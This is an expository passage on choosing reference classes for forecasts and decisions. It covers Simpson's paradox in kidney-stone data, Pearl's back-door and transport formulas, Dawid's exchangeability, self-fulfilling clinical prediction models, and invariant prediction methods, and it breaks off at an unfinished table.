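Williamson gives the example of a breast cancer project that combined separate datasets to identify patients whose risk of recurrence was high enough to justify harsh chemotherapy. The researchers had clinical records of 4,731 patients, two genetic datasets of 502 and 119 cases, and a published study linking a genetic change to the tumor's hormone receptors. None of these sources covered all the variables, so the researchers merged them into a single graph. Williamson says the data were too sparse for the resulting probabilities to count as estimates of real frequencies. He treats them as rational degrees of belief on which a doctor can act. He reports no test of how well they predicted recurrence.

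His approach also departs from standard Bayesianism, which derives all of a person's conditional beliefs from a single initial probability distribution. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, argues that this conflicts with the narrowest-class rule. In his example, 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, as do 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis. Cheesewright is 21. A forecaster who knows both statistics and applies the rule would reason as follows:

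1. If nobody knows whether Cheesewright has tuberculosis, his probability of a cough is 0.17.
2. If he has it, the probability is 0.97.
3. If he doesn't have it, the probability is 0.17, because there are no separate statistics for 21-year-olds without tuberculosis.

In standard Bayesianism, the first figure must be an average of the other two, weighted by the probability s that he has tuberculosis:

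0.17 = 0.97s + 0.17(1 − s)

This is true only if s = 0, so the forecaster would have to be certain that Cheesewright doesn't have tuberculosis.

An obvious reply is that the third step is wrong. If 5% of 21-year-olds have tuberculosis, then the rate of coughs among the others must be (0.17 − 0.05 × 0.97)/0.95, or about 13%. Williamson thinks this reply makes the rule too easy to undermine. For almost any forecast, someone could truthfully say that Cheesewright lacks some factors that make coughs more common, and this would push his probability below 17% even if nobody named the factors. Williamson prefers to keep all three steps and give up the single initial distribution, so that the forecaster works out the maximum-entropy beliefs from scratch for each body of evidence.

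Many forecasters would probably rather accept the 13%, which follows from the statistics by simple arithmetic. In any case, Williamson's proposed rule for using frequencies applies only when there is a unique narrowest class with relevant figures, so it doesn't settle Smith's case, which still needs a way of combining two classes.

### When causes interact

Every number given for Jones depends on a rule for combining the two classes, and a causal graph doesn't supply that rule. The graph A → disease ← B shows that both toxins affect the disease, but not that their chances of failing to cause it multiply.

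Suppose A and B are drugs rather than toxins, and 150 people take both. If B prevents the body from absorbing A, these people have roughly the same risk as from B alone. If B prevents the body from clearing A, a normal dose of A could build up until nearly all of them fall ill. If the drugs neutralize each other, perhaps none of them fall ill. All these outcomes are compatible with rates of 30% and 40%.

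The 2,000 patients used earlier to illustrate Vityaev's rules show how large the error can be. Overall, 45.5% of them recovered, compared with 86% of those who received penicillin and 5% of those with resistant strains. Suppose one hospital had recorded only treatment and recovery, and another only strain and recovery. The rule for independent symptoms, which is also the maximum-entropy rule, would give a treated patient with a resistant strain a 28% chance of recovery, but in the full records only 5% of such patients recovered.

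Knowing that penicillin does nothing against resistant bacteria would have corrected the forecast. Patients with resistant strains recover at the same rate with or without the drug, so their overall recovery rate of 5% must also be the rate for those who received it. A doctor could work this out with no records of the combination, but would need to know how penicillin and resistance interact, which the arrows alone don't show.

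Without that kind of knowledge, it is hard to improve on Reichenbach's advice to collect more data, and a small sample may be enough. With 100 people from the overlap, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, which is usually small enough to tell 72% from 53%. Collecting enough records becomes impractical when many attributes matter, because most hospitals would have no patients with many of the combinations.

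## Statistics for forecasting and statistics for acting

Even complete records of patients exactly like Jones can mislead a doctor choosing a treatment. Pearl (2021) points out in *Causation and Decision Theory* that people who go to the doctor are more likely to be seriously ill than people who don't, so anyone who chose actions by such frequencies would avoid doctors to stay well. An insurer can still use the same frequency to estimate a stranger's health, so forecasting and choosing an action can call for different reference classes even when the records are the same.

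### Kidney stones

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared several treatments for kidney stones. They counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%). Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a form of keyhole surgery, succeeded in 289 of 350 (83%) and cost about half as much.

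*Confounding*, a post on the computer scientist Léon Bottou's website, divides the same patients by the size of their stones:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole surgery | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery for both small and large stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. It happened because doctors mostly used open surgery for large stones, which are harder to treat by either method. Large stones made up 75% of the open operations and only 23% of the keyhole ones.

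If an insurer knows only that a patient had keyhole surgery, 83% is the right forecast of success. It takes into account that keyhole patients usually had small stones. But choosing keyhole surgery doesn't make a stone smaller. A doctor who knows the stone's size should compare the two treatments for stones of that size, and open surgery's success rate is then four to six percentage points higher. If the size is unknown, the pooled figures favor keyhole surgery, even though open surgery has the higher success rate for both small and large stones. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) quotes the statistician Melvin Novick, who called this sort of advice "ridiculous".

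### The back-door criterion

The causal graph for the kidney stones has three arrows:

```
stone size → treatment
stone size → success
treatment → success
```

Treatment and success are connected in two ways. One is the arrow between them, and the other is the path treatment ← stone size → success, which would produce an association even if both treatments worked equally well. Pearl calls a path that starts with an arrow into the treatment a back-door path. His back-door criterion states which variables, Z, are enough to separate the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y from these other associations:

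1. Z contains no effects of X, direct or indirect.
2. Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

If Z meets both conditions, the adjustment formula gives the result of an intervention:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values z of Z

The formula follows from the product rule for causal graphs. The graph for the kidney stones gives

P(size) × P(treatment | size) × P(success | treatment, size)

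As with the barometer needle, the middle factor drops out when someone sets the treatment from outside. The treatment's overall success rate is then the average of its success rates for each stone size, weighted by how common that size is among all patients. The pooled rates in the table instead weight each size by how common it was among patients who had that treatment.

Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones, so:

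P(success | do(open surgery)) = 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.83

P(success | do(keyhole surgery)) = 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.78

By coincidence, these are almost exactly the pooled figures swapped around.

The same method can estimate the results of other policies. Using keyhole surgery for every small stone and open surgery for every large one would succeed in about 80% of cases, the same as the doctors' actual mix. Giving everyone open surgery would raise the success rate by about three percentage points, but it would cost more and carry more risk of complications, so the doctors' habit of reserving it for large stones was sensible.

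The criterion requires less than Cartwright's definition of a cause, which holds all the other causes of the outcome fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that blocking the back-door paths is enough to remove confounding. If a patient's age affects success but did not influence the choice of treatment and is not connected with anything that did, the doctor can leave it out.

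### The same numbers with a different story

The same numbers in the table could describe a trial in which a coin toss decides which of two drugs each of 700 patients takes. Drug A has the figures for open surgery, and drug B has those for keyhole surgery. The columns now show whether a patient's blood pressure was normal or high a week after taking the drug, instead of stone size.

Patients on drug A recover more often than patients on drug B if their blood pressure is normal, and also if it is high. Yet the doctor should now prescribe drug B. It left 270 of 350 patients with normal blood pressure, compared with 87 of 350 for drug A, and that is part of how it helps them. The graph is:

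```
drug → blood pressure
blood pressure → recovery
drug → recovery
```

No arrow points into the drug, so there are no back-door paths to block. The criterion's first condition also rules out adjusting for blood pressure. The pooled figures, 83% recovery with drug B and 78% with drug A, therefore give the total effect. Adjusting for blood pressure would reverse the comparison by removing part of drug B's benefit.

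The comparison at equal blood pressure might still matter to a doctor who could control blood pressure by other means. It would then show what the drugs do apart from their effect on blood pressure, provided no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery.

A forecaster who has only the table can't tell which story is true. According to Pearl, the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick made this point in 1981 by applying the same numbers first to patients of different sexes and then to plants of different heights. Pearl also gives a theorem that explains why the reversal seems absurd in one kind of story and not in the other. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must also make that outcome more likely overall, as long as the action doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes. Choosing an operation doesn't change how many patients have large stones,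 but choosing a drug does change how many have high blood pressure.

Salmon's rule is to divide a class whenever the division changes the probability of the outcome, so it would divide the patients in both stories. That is right for forecasting, since a doctor who learns a patient's blood pressure after a week should use it to update the forecast. But the same division gives the wrong answer for choosing a drug at the start.

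### How selection creates false effects

Adjusting for a common effect can link two unrelated variables, as adjusting for coughing linked cancer and allergies, and people can mistake that link for causation. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen with the phone apps that collected data on covid-19. People who exercised little and people with symptoms may both have been more likely to use such an app.

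Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 people exercise, and that 10% of them are infected, as are 10% of the rest. The app attracts different shares of each group:

| | Infected people who use the app | Uninfected people who use the app | Infection rate among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 250 of 500 | 450 of 4,500 | 250 of 700 (36%) |
| Don't exercise | 300 of 500 | 1,800 of 4,500 | 300 of 2,100 (14%) |

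Exercise has no effect on infection in this example, but app users who exercise are more than twice as likely to be infected as those who don't. The 36% infection rate is a good forecast for an app user who exercises, because active people who use the app often have symptoms, but it is no reason to stop exercising. The analyst may not notice the problem, since the data contain only app users and nobody chose to adjust for anything.

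A study of the records of more than 17 million British adults used many factors at once to estimate the risk of dying from covid-19, and it estimated a lower risk for current smokers than for non-smokers. The researchers warned against reading this as an effect of smoking, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, some policymakers did, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

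The likely explanation is that the model also included respiratory disease. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so comparing smokers and non-smokers with equally bad lungs hides part of the harm, as in the blood-pressure example. Some unmeasured genetic weakness may also cause respiratory disease. A non-smoker with bad lungs would then be more likely than a smoker with bad lungs to have that weakness, which might itself raise the risk of death.

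It might seem safe to adjust for everything that happened before the treatment, but Pearl shows that this can fail too. Suppose that anxious patients are more likely to request both a scan and, later, a certain drug. Patients with a hidden illness are also more likely to have the scan, and more likely to die:

drug ← anxiety → scan ← hidden illness → death

This back-door path is already blocked, because the scan is a common effect. Comparing only patients who had the scan opens the path. Among these patients, those who took the drug are more likely to have had the scan out of anxiety, and so less likely to be ill, which makes the drug look as if it saves lives. The analyst should therefore ignore the scan, even though it came before the drug.

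### Accurate forecasts that misguide treatment

In the 1990s, researchers tested machine-learning models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others to hospital. In the data, patients who also had asthma were less likely to die, so a model trained on that data rated them low-risk. But as van Geloven and colleagues explain, these patients had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care.

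Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A forecast of 5% is accurate as long as hospitals keep giving them intensive care. If a hospital sends them home because of the forecast, four times as many die. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) judges that the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The model also predicted lower risks for patients with a history of heart disease or chest pain.

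Anyone who builds such a model has to decide how to handle past treatment, and this is a choice of reference class. Van Geloven and colleagues show that each of the usual choices can fail:

- **Patients with the same treatment status.** A model based on over 400,000 New Zealanders gives a certain woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If the user changes only the entry for medication, her risk falls to 8%. Stopping the medication probably wouldn't lower her risk. Doctors tend to prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out.
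- **Only patients who had the treatment.** A review of 58 studies that built models for patients on heart-lung machines found that all of them used only data from patients who had been put on the machine. Yet 11 of the studies said their main aim was to help doctors decide whether to use it.
- **Everyone, ignoring treatment.** British doctors use a model called QRISK3 to decide who should take statins. It ignores the fact that some people in its data started taking statins later on, so a patient may look low-risk because similar people took the drug that the doctor is now considering withholding.

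Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. It decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumors respond better to it.

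Here is a version with numbers. There are 100 patients of each kind, and the hospital used to treat all of them:

| | Alive after six months, before the model | Alive after six months, with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumors | 70 (treated) | 70 (treated) |
| Fast-growing tumors | 50 (treated) | 30 (untreated) |

Using the model causes 20 more patients to die within six months, yet its AUC, a standard measure of predictive performance, rises from 0.60 to 0.70. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because survival rates in the two patient groups now differ more.

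Comparing the model's percentages with actual survival would reveal a change, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 30% survived. But a helpful model would fail that check too. If doctors treat everyone with a high predicted risk of heart attack and the treatment works, fewer of those patients have heart attacks than the model predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's percentages are right both before and after doctors start using it, then using it made no difference to outcomes. Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one.

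Such harm can be hard to detect later. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers a rule that denies heart-lung machines to patients with a forecast survival chance below 10%, which might exclude people who have had stem-cell transplants. If the machines improved enough to save these patients, nobody would find out, because none of them would be put on one. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast.

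Other models are accurate because they pick up on what doctors have already decided. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, discuss an early version of a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUC was 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only the predictions made before the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In a similar test of a later version, the AUC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

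Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing a model by giving it to some randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Even in such a trial, "using the model" can mean several things. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes between doctors who strictly follow a model's recommendations and doctors who modify them, and between treatments that always go ahead as intended and those that sometimes don't. Each combination can have a different effect on patients.

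### Which past cases are like mine

The statistician Philip Dawid starts his account of causal reasoning from the choice of comparison cases. His *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2021) describes most of what people call causal inference as "assisted decision making", in which someone uses data about other people to decide what to do.

His example is a person with a headache who is considering aspirin. She needs two probability distributions for how long the headache will last, one if she takes aspirin and one if she doesn't. She then chooses the action whose distribution she prefers. To estimate the first distribution, she looks for people who took aspirin and whose headaches are exchangeable with hers, meaning that her probabilities wouldn't change if the cases swapped places. Suppose she knows that evening headaches usually last longer. People who had evening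 headaches aren't exchangeable with the others if she knows which people they are, but they may be if she has no idea who had which kind.

She needs a second group of people who didn't take aspirin. Both groups have to be like her, so they also have to be like each other in everything except the aspirin. Whether the groups are alike depends on how people came to take it. Dawid therefore distinguishes the treatment someone was going to get from the one they actually get. In ordinary records these are always the same, but we can imagine somebody taking the aspirin away at the last moment.

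Suppose there are 100 morning headaches, which last two hours, and 100 evening headaches, which last four. Aspirin shortens every headache by an hour. People choose to take it for 80 of the evening headaches and 20 of the morning ones. The average durations would be:

| | With aspirin | Without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Headaches for which people chose aspirin | 2.6 hours | 3.6 hours (never observed) |
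| Headaches for which people chose no aspirin | 1.4 hours (never observed) | 2.4 hours |

The records contain only the 2.6 and the 2.4, so aspirin appears to prolong headaches by 12 minutes.

The simple comparison would be valid if, in each column, both rows had the same distribution of durations. Dawid calls this condition ignorability. Let Y be the outcome, T\* the treatment someone was going to get and T the treatment they get. The condition is

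P(Y | T\* = 1, T = t) = P(Y | T\* = 0, T = t), for t = 0 and t = 1

Nobody can test this assumption with these records, because each column has an unobserved cell. Justifying it requires an argument from outside the data, and the most convincing one is that a randomizing device determined who took aspirin.

Even if ignorability fails overall, it may hold among similar cases. Dawid calls X a sufficient covariate if it is settled before treatment and if, among cases with the same X, knowing which treatment people were going to get does not help predict the outcome. Here X is the time of day. If the woman has an evening headache, she should compare three hours to four. If she thinks both kinds of headache are equally likely, averaging over them gives two hours with aspirin and three without, which matches the result of the adjustment formula.

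Dawid gets these results without the do(x) notation, and his graphs encode fewer causal assumptions than Pearl's. Pearl assumes that someone could in principle intervene on any variable in a graph, so every arrow is causal. Dawid adds a separate marker for interventions only where they make sense, and he draws no causal conclusions from the other arrows.

Lindley and Novick also used exchangeability to explain which table to trust. Pearl objects that causal considerations alone guided their judgements about exchangeability. That seems right, since it is hard to judge whether aspirin takers resemble the woman without asking why they took aspirin. Dawid makes that question explicit by separating the treatment a person chooses from the one they actually receive.

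Dawid's test can show that a class is unsuitable for making a decision, but several classes may still pass. The woman could compare her headache with other people's or with her own past headaches, and the two comparisons might give different answers. Dawid accepts this and denies that there is one objective distribution for her to discover.

### Causes that nobody recorded

Adjustment works only if the records include enough variables to block every back-door path. *Confounding* raises the possibility that the availability of an experienced surgeon affected both the choice of kidney operation and its success. The following division of the patients with large stones is invented, but it adds up to the real totals:

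| Large stones | Experienced surgeon | Other surgeons | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 170 of 213 (80%) | 22 of 50 (44%) | 192 of 263 (73%) |
| Keyhole surgery | 18 of 20 (90%) | 37 of 60 (62%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |

If these were the facts, keyhole surgery would be better for large stones after all. Another unrecorded factor could reverse the result again. Pearl gives the example of a study in which students who smoke get higher grades than students who don't. They get lower grades when compared with non-smokers of the same age, but higher grades when compared with non-smokers of the same age and parental income.

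Without assumptions about how doctors chose treatments, we can learn very little from the records. Half of the 700 kidney patients never had open surgery, and it might have succeeded for all of them or for none. If everyone had had open surgery, the success rate could therefore have been anywhere from 273/700 (39%) to 623/700 (89%). For keyhole surgery, the range is 41% to 91%.

Knowing how the hospitals worked can make some of these possibilities implausible. In the invented table, experienced surgeons performed 81% of the open operations on large stones but only 25% of the keyhole ones. Someone who knew that the same surgeons performed both kinds of operation could rule out the table.

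Adjustment also fails if some kind of patient never received one of the treatments. If doctors had never used open surgery on small stones, there would be no data for estimating P(success | open surgery, small stone), which the formula requires. The more variables an analyst adjusts for, the more combinations of treatment and patient type have no data.

For patients who return many times, analysts need further assumptions. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) presents a method that can estimate risks under treatment from limited health records. The method assumes that any change in a patient's risk factors after the first visits is due to treatment, although, for example, blood pressure also tends to rise with age. Dropping the assumption would require data on how risk factors develop without treatment, which are hard to get.

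Assigning treatments at random removes the back-door paths, including those through causes that nobody has thought of. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) notes that randomized trials also help with checking forecasts, because the untreated group shows how well a model predicts what happens without treatment, even if most patients outside the trial receive it. But van Geloven and colleagues point out that trials are often small and have strict rules about who can take part, so a doctor may have good evidence about a treatment's effect on people who differ from the patient.

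## Carrying statistics to a new population

Suppose a trial gives a new drug to people in a town where half the adults are young and half are old. The drug works for 80% of the young patients and 50% of the old ones, so its overall success rate is 65%. That rate is accurate for the trial group, but Jones doesn't belong to that group. He lives in another town, where four in five adults are old.

If age is the only relevant difference between the towns and the doctor knows that Jones is old, his chance of success is 50% in either town. But a health service deciding whether to buy the drug for the whole second town needs the overall rate there, which is also the right forecast for a resident of unknown age:

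0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.56

The calculation combines the trial's success rates with the second town's age mix. This is an example of transport, which means using results from one population to draw conclusions about another while stating how the two differ. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out when such calculations are justified. They complain that researchers mostly list "threats", or reasons why a result might not carry over, and rarely state the assumptions under which it would. Listing threats looks prudent and avoids the criticism that a stated assumption would invite.

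### Marking where two populations differ

Pearl and Bareinboim state the assumptions in a selection diagram. This is a causal graph for both populations with an extra node, S, that has an arrow to every variable that may behave differently in the two. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes S as standing for unobserved factors that could cause the differences. For the two towns, the diagram is:

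```
S → age → recovery
drug → recovery
```

If S has no arrow to a variable, that variable must depend on its direct causes in the same way in both populations. Here S has no arrow to recovery, so the diagram includes the assumption that people of the same age respond equally well to the drug in both towns.

Let P\* stand for probabilities in the second town, which are the probabilities given S. The success rate there follows in three steps:

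```
P*(recovery | do(drug))

1. Split by age:
   = Σ P(recovery | do(drug), age, S) × P(age | do(drug), S)

2. Age screens off S from recovery:
   = Σ P(recovery | do(drug), age) × P(age | do(drug), S)

3. The drug doesn't change anyone's age:
   = Σ P(recovery | do(drug), age) × P(age | S)
```

The last line is the transport formula. With x for the treatment, y for the outcome and z for age, it is

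P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

It resembles the adjustment formula, but its weights come from the new population.

Steps 2 and 3 use the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for simplifying expressions that contain interventions. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives a general test for transport. A result carries over if the rules can produce an expression in which S appears only in terms without a "do". Researchers can estimate those terms by observing the new population and the rest from the trial. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that this condition is also necessary for transporting the overall effect of a treatment, so if no such expression exists, the diagram doesn't justify transporting that effect.

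Transport would fail if the towns might also have different strains of bacteria that nobody has identified, because S would then have an arrow to recovery and age would no longer screen it off. Nastl and Hardt give a real example in which smaller school classes improved test results in Tennessee but did much less in California. They regard such variation as normal and cite Cartwright's view that causal regularities are often narrower than people think. A selection diagram can represent the difference with an arrow from S to test results, but the Tennessee figures are then of little use in California until someone finds out what differs and measures it in both states.

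### Proxies and intermediate steps

*The Do-Calculus Revisited* gives two examples where a forecaster would be wrong to reweight by whatever differs between two populations. The versions below use invented numbers.

Suppose the trial recorded whether patients had gray hair instead of how old they were. Of the old patients, 80% had gray hair, as did 20% of the young. The drug then worked for 56% of the gray-haired patients and 74% of the others. A third town has the same age mix as the trial, but hair dye is more popular there and only 20% of adults have gray hair:

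recovery ← age → gray hair ← S

Reweighting by hair color gives 0.2 × 0.56 + 0.8 × 0.74, or 70%. But dyeing their hair doesn't make people younger, so the right answer is the trial's original 65%:

P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

In Jones's town, where people are older but dye their hair no more than in the trial, 68% have gray hair. Reweighting by hair color gives 62%, closer to the true 56% than the trial's 65% but still too high, because a gray-haired person in the town is more likely to be old than one in the trial. A forecaster who knows only how many people have gray hair can't tell which of these situations applies.

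The formula changes again if the populations differ in a step between treatment and outcome. Suppose the drug works by reaching a certain level in the blood:

```
drug → blood level → recovery
S → blood level
```

In the trial, 70% of patients reached that level. Of those, 80% recovered, compared with 30% of the rest, which again gives 65% overall. In a fourth town, the local diet hinders absorption, and only 40% of the people who take the drug reach the level. The weights must now come from people who take the drug:

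P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | x)

= 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50

If only a quarter of residents take the drug, then 10% of all residents reach the level, but the formula that worked for age would give 35%. The new formula is also correct only if the people who choose to take the drug absorb it as well as anyone else would.

### Finding relations that hold everywhere

A forecaster who has no graph can look for relations that have stayed the same in several populations. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the idea that predictions from a causal model generally still work after someone intervenes on the predictors or changes the whole environment, while other predictions can go badly wrong. Their method, invariant causal prediction, reverses this reasoning to find causes:

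1. Collect data from several environments, such as different hospitals or experiments. The outcome must depend on its direct causes in the same way in all of them.
2. For every possible set of predictors, including the empty set, test whether the outcome has the same relation to those predictors in every environment.
3. Accept the sets that pass.
4. Keep only the predictors that belong to all the accepted sets.

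In the barometer example, the pressure at the first weather station is again low on 30% of days, and the barometer is right 95% of the time. At a second station, the pressure is low on half of all days and the barometer is right only 80% of the time. At both stations, storms follow 60% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days.

| Predictors | Chance of a storm, first station | Chance of a storm, second station | Accept? |
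|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 32.5% | No |
| Needle | 54% if it falls, 6% if not | 49% if it falls, 16% if not | No |
| Pressure | 60% if low, 5% if not | 60% if low, 5% if not | Yes |
| Needle and pressure | 60% if low, 5% if not | 60% if low, 5% if not | Yes |

The accepted sets have only pressure in common, so the method identifies pressure as a cause of storms. Keeping only the predictors shared by every accepted set makes the method cautious. The complete set of direct causes should pass unless a test wrongly rejects it by chance, and if it does pass, any predictor that remains must be one of those causes.

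But this caution often means that the method names no causes. Suppose the stations had differed only in the quality of their barometers. Storms would then follow on 21.5% of days at both, so the empty set would pass. It shares no members with any other set, so the method would name no causes. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, report that this often happens in practice, because the environments are too similar or because hidden common causes affect the outcome. When they tried to predict one gene's activity from that of nine others, no set of predictors passed.

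The method can correctly identify a cause and still be a poor basis for forecasts. In an artificial example from Kostin and colleagues, skin cancer has two causes and two symptoms, and the two populations in the data differ only in how common the first cause is. Every set of variables that includes the first cause passes the test, so the method names only that cause. But if the second cause is more common in a new population, forecasts based only on the first will be too low. A relation between an outcome and its causes is reliable only if it includes all the direct causes that might change.

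### Invariant risk minimization

Twenty predictors have more than a million possible sets, and an image can have thousands of pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) therefore proposes training a program to find stable predictors itself. The program has two parts. One, φ, turns the raw data into a smaller set of features, and the other, w, makes a forecast from those features. Training looks for the φ and w with the lowest total error, subject to a condition:

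```
Minimize:    Σ error of (w applied to φ) in each environment

Condition:   in every environment, no other w would do
             better with the same φ
```

The condition allows features based on pressure but rules out using the needle alone. After the needle falls, the best forecast is 54% at the first station and 49% at the second, so no single w is best at both.

Checking the condition exactly is difficult, so in practice researchers add a penalty to the error. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* gives a version of it:

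Σ [ R(h) + λ × (slope of R(w × h) at w = 1)² ], summed over environments

R(h) is the average error of a forecasting rule h in one environment. The penalty depends on the slope of this error at w = 1, where w is a number that multiplies all the rule's forecasts. If the rule is already the best for that environment, changing w slightly makes almost no difference to the error, so the slope is zero. λ sets the size of the penalty.

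A slope of zero shows only that scaling the forecasts up or down wouldn't help, and a different rule might still do better. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) traces several failures to the gap between the full condition and this practical version. The paper shows that the practical version can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems and do worse in new environments than ordinary training. The practical version is also extremely sensitive to which cases are in the sample.

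The theory behind the method has gaps too. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives a guarantee only for linear models, and the number of environments it requires grows with the number of parameters in φ, though two were often enough in the paper's experiments.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a nonlinear rule that matches the ideal stable rule on all but a small share p of the training cases. The variance of its error rate across environments is at most p²/4. If p is 1%, the standard deviation is at most half a percentage point, so the rule would look almost perfectly stable. But it could still forecast badly for the remaining 1%, and such cases might be common in a new population.

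Even with a better penalty, invariant risk minimization would still need environments that differ in the right way. In the skin-cancer example, the relation between cancer and all four predictors is the same in both training populations. According to Kostin and colleagues, the method therefore learns the same rule as ordinary training, one that uses both symptoms. If one symptom looks different on another population's skin, that rule can fail badly, and the forecaster could not have foreseen the failure from the training data.

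The same example shows that stable predictors need not be causes, since the other symptom keeps the same relation to the disease in all the populations and improves the forecast. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* assumes in the proof of its main theorem that any invariant feature is causal, and this symptom is a counterexample.

### Tests on sixteen real tasks

Nastl and Hardt compared causal predictors with all available predictors, mainly to test how well forecasts carry over to new groups. Each of their 16 datasets contains several groups, which they call domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes task. They trained models on some groups, then tested them on people from those groups and from a group the models had not seen. The main results required about 42,000 models.

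In the new group, too, the models that used every variable were at least as accurate as the causal ones in all 16 tasks, allowing for the margin of error. They also had a significantly smaller drop in accuracy in seven tasks, so the results don't support the argument that causal predictors lose less accuracy when the population changes, even if they start out less accurate. Causal predictors had the smaller drop only for hospital deaths, where the models predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

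Some of the differences were small. On the diabetes task, every kind of model, including one that always predicted the more common outcome, was correct about 83% of the time in the new group. Overall accuracy is a crude measure for such a task, but Nastl and Hardt got similar results with a measure that gives both outcomes equal weight.

Five tasks included variables that are probably effects of the outcome. Used alone, these variables predicted no better than a constant forecast within the original groups, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new group. Yet adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new group in all five tasks.

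Methods designed to find stable relations did not help either. Eight tasks had enough groups to test invariant risk minimization and four related methods, and none of the five methods beat ordinary models trained on the longer list of possible causes. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. Another algorithm identified causes in four of 14 tasks, but it questionably listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

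Mistakes in the lists of causes probably don't explain these results. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of variables for each task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions were all in a task that involved predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, and all left out the skill that the question tested. That skill is clearly a cause of getting the answer right, so dropping a cause made the forecasts carry over better, which Nastl and Hardt could not explain.

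One reason extra variables help, Reddy and colleagues explain, is that they can stand in for hidden common causes. Suppose that poverty raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 30%. The data don't include poverty, but they do include whether each person receives food stamps, and 90% of poor people and 10% of others receive them. In one region 20% of people are poor, so 14% have the disease. In another 60% are poor, so 22% have it. A forecaster who learned the rates in the first region and ignored food stamps would predict 14% for the second. Using food stamps raises the average forecast to 18%. Food stamps don't cause the disease, but as a proxy for poverty they correct part of the error, as gray hair does in the example of the older town.

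Nastl and Hardt suggest a simpler explanation for some tasks. If the groups contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best prediction for each kind is the same in every group, and a model that has learned it from all the variables would not improve if any were dropped.

Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory in favor of causal predictors. Under that theory, a forecast from the outcome's direct causes has the lowest possible worst-case error if the data include all the direct causes, the outcome keeps depending on them in the same way, and the other variables can change by any amount. The tests suggest that ordinary datasets seldom meet these conditions. Nastl and Hardt name two medical problems where causal methods may do better. One is predicting who would die of pneumonia outside hospital. Patients with asthma looked low-risk because they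 received intensive care, which they would lose outside hospital. The other is predicting hospital deaths after a change of record-keeping system.

### How large the change has to be

Kostin and colleagues use their skin-cancer example to calculate when stable predictors become worthwhile. They treat the disease as a numerical score. In the new population, both causes and one symptom are higher by an amount t, measured in standard deviations of each variable's own random variation. The change in the symptom comes on top of any change in the disease. The other symptom remains a reliable sign. Their formulas give these average squared errors for rules learned in the old population:

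| Predictors | No change | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
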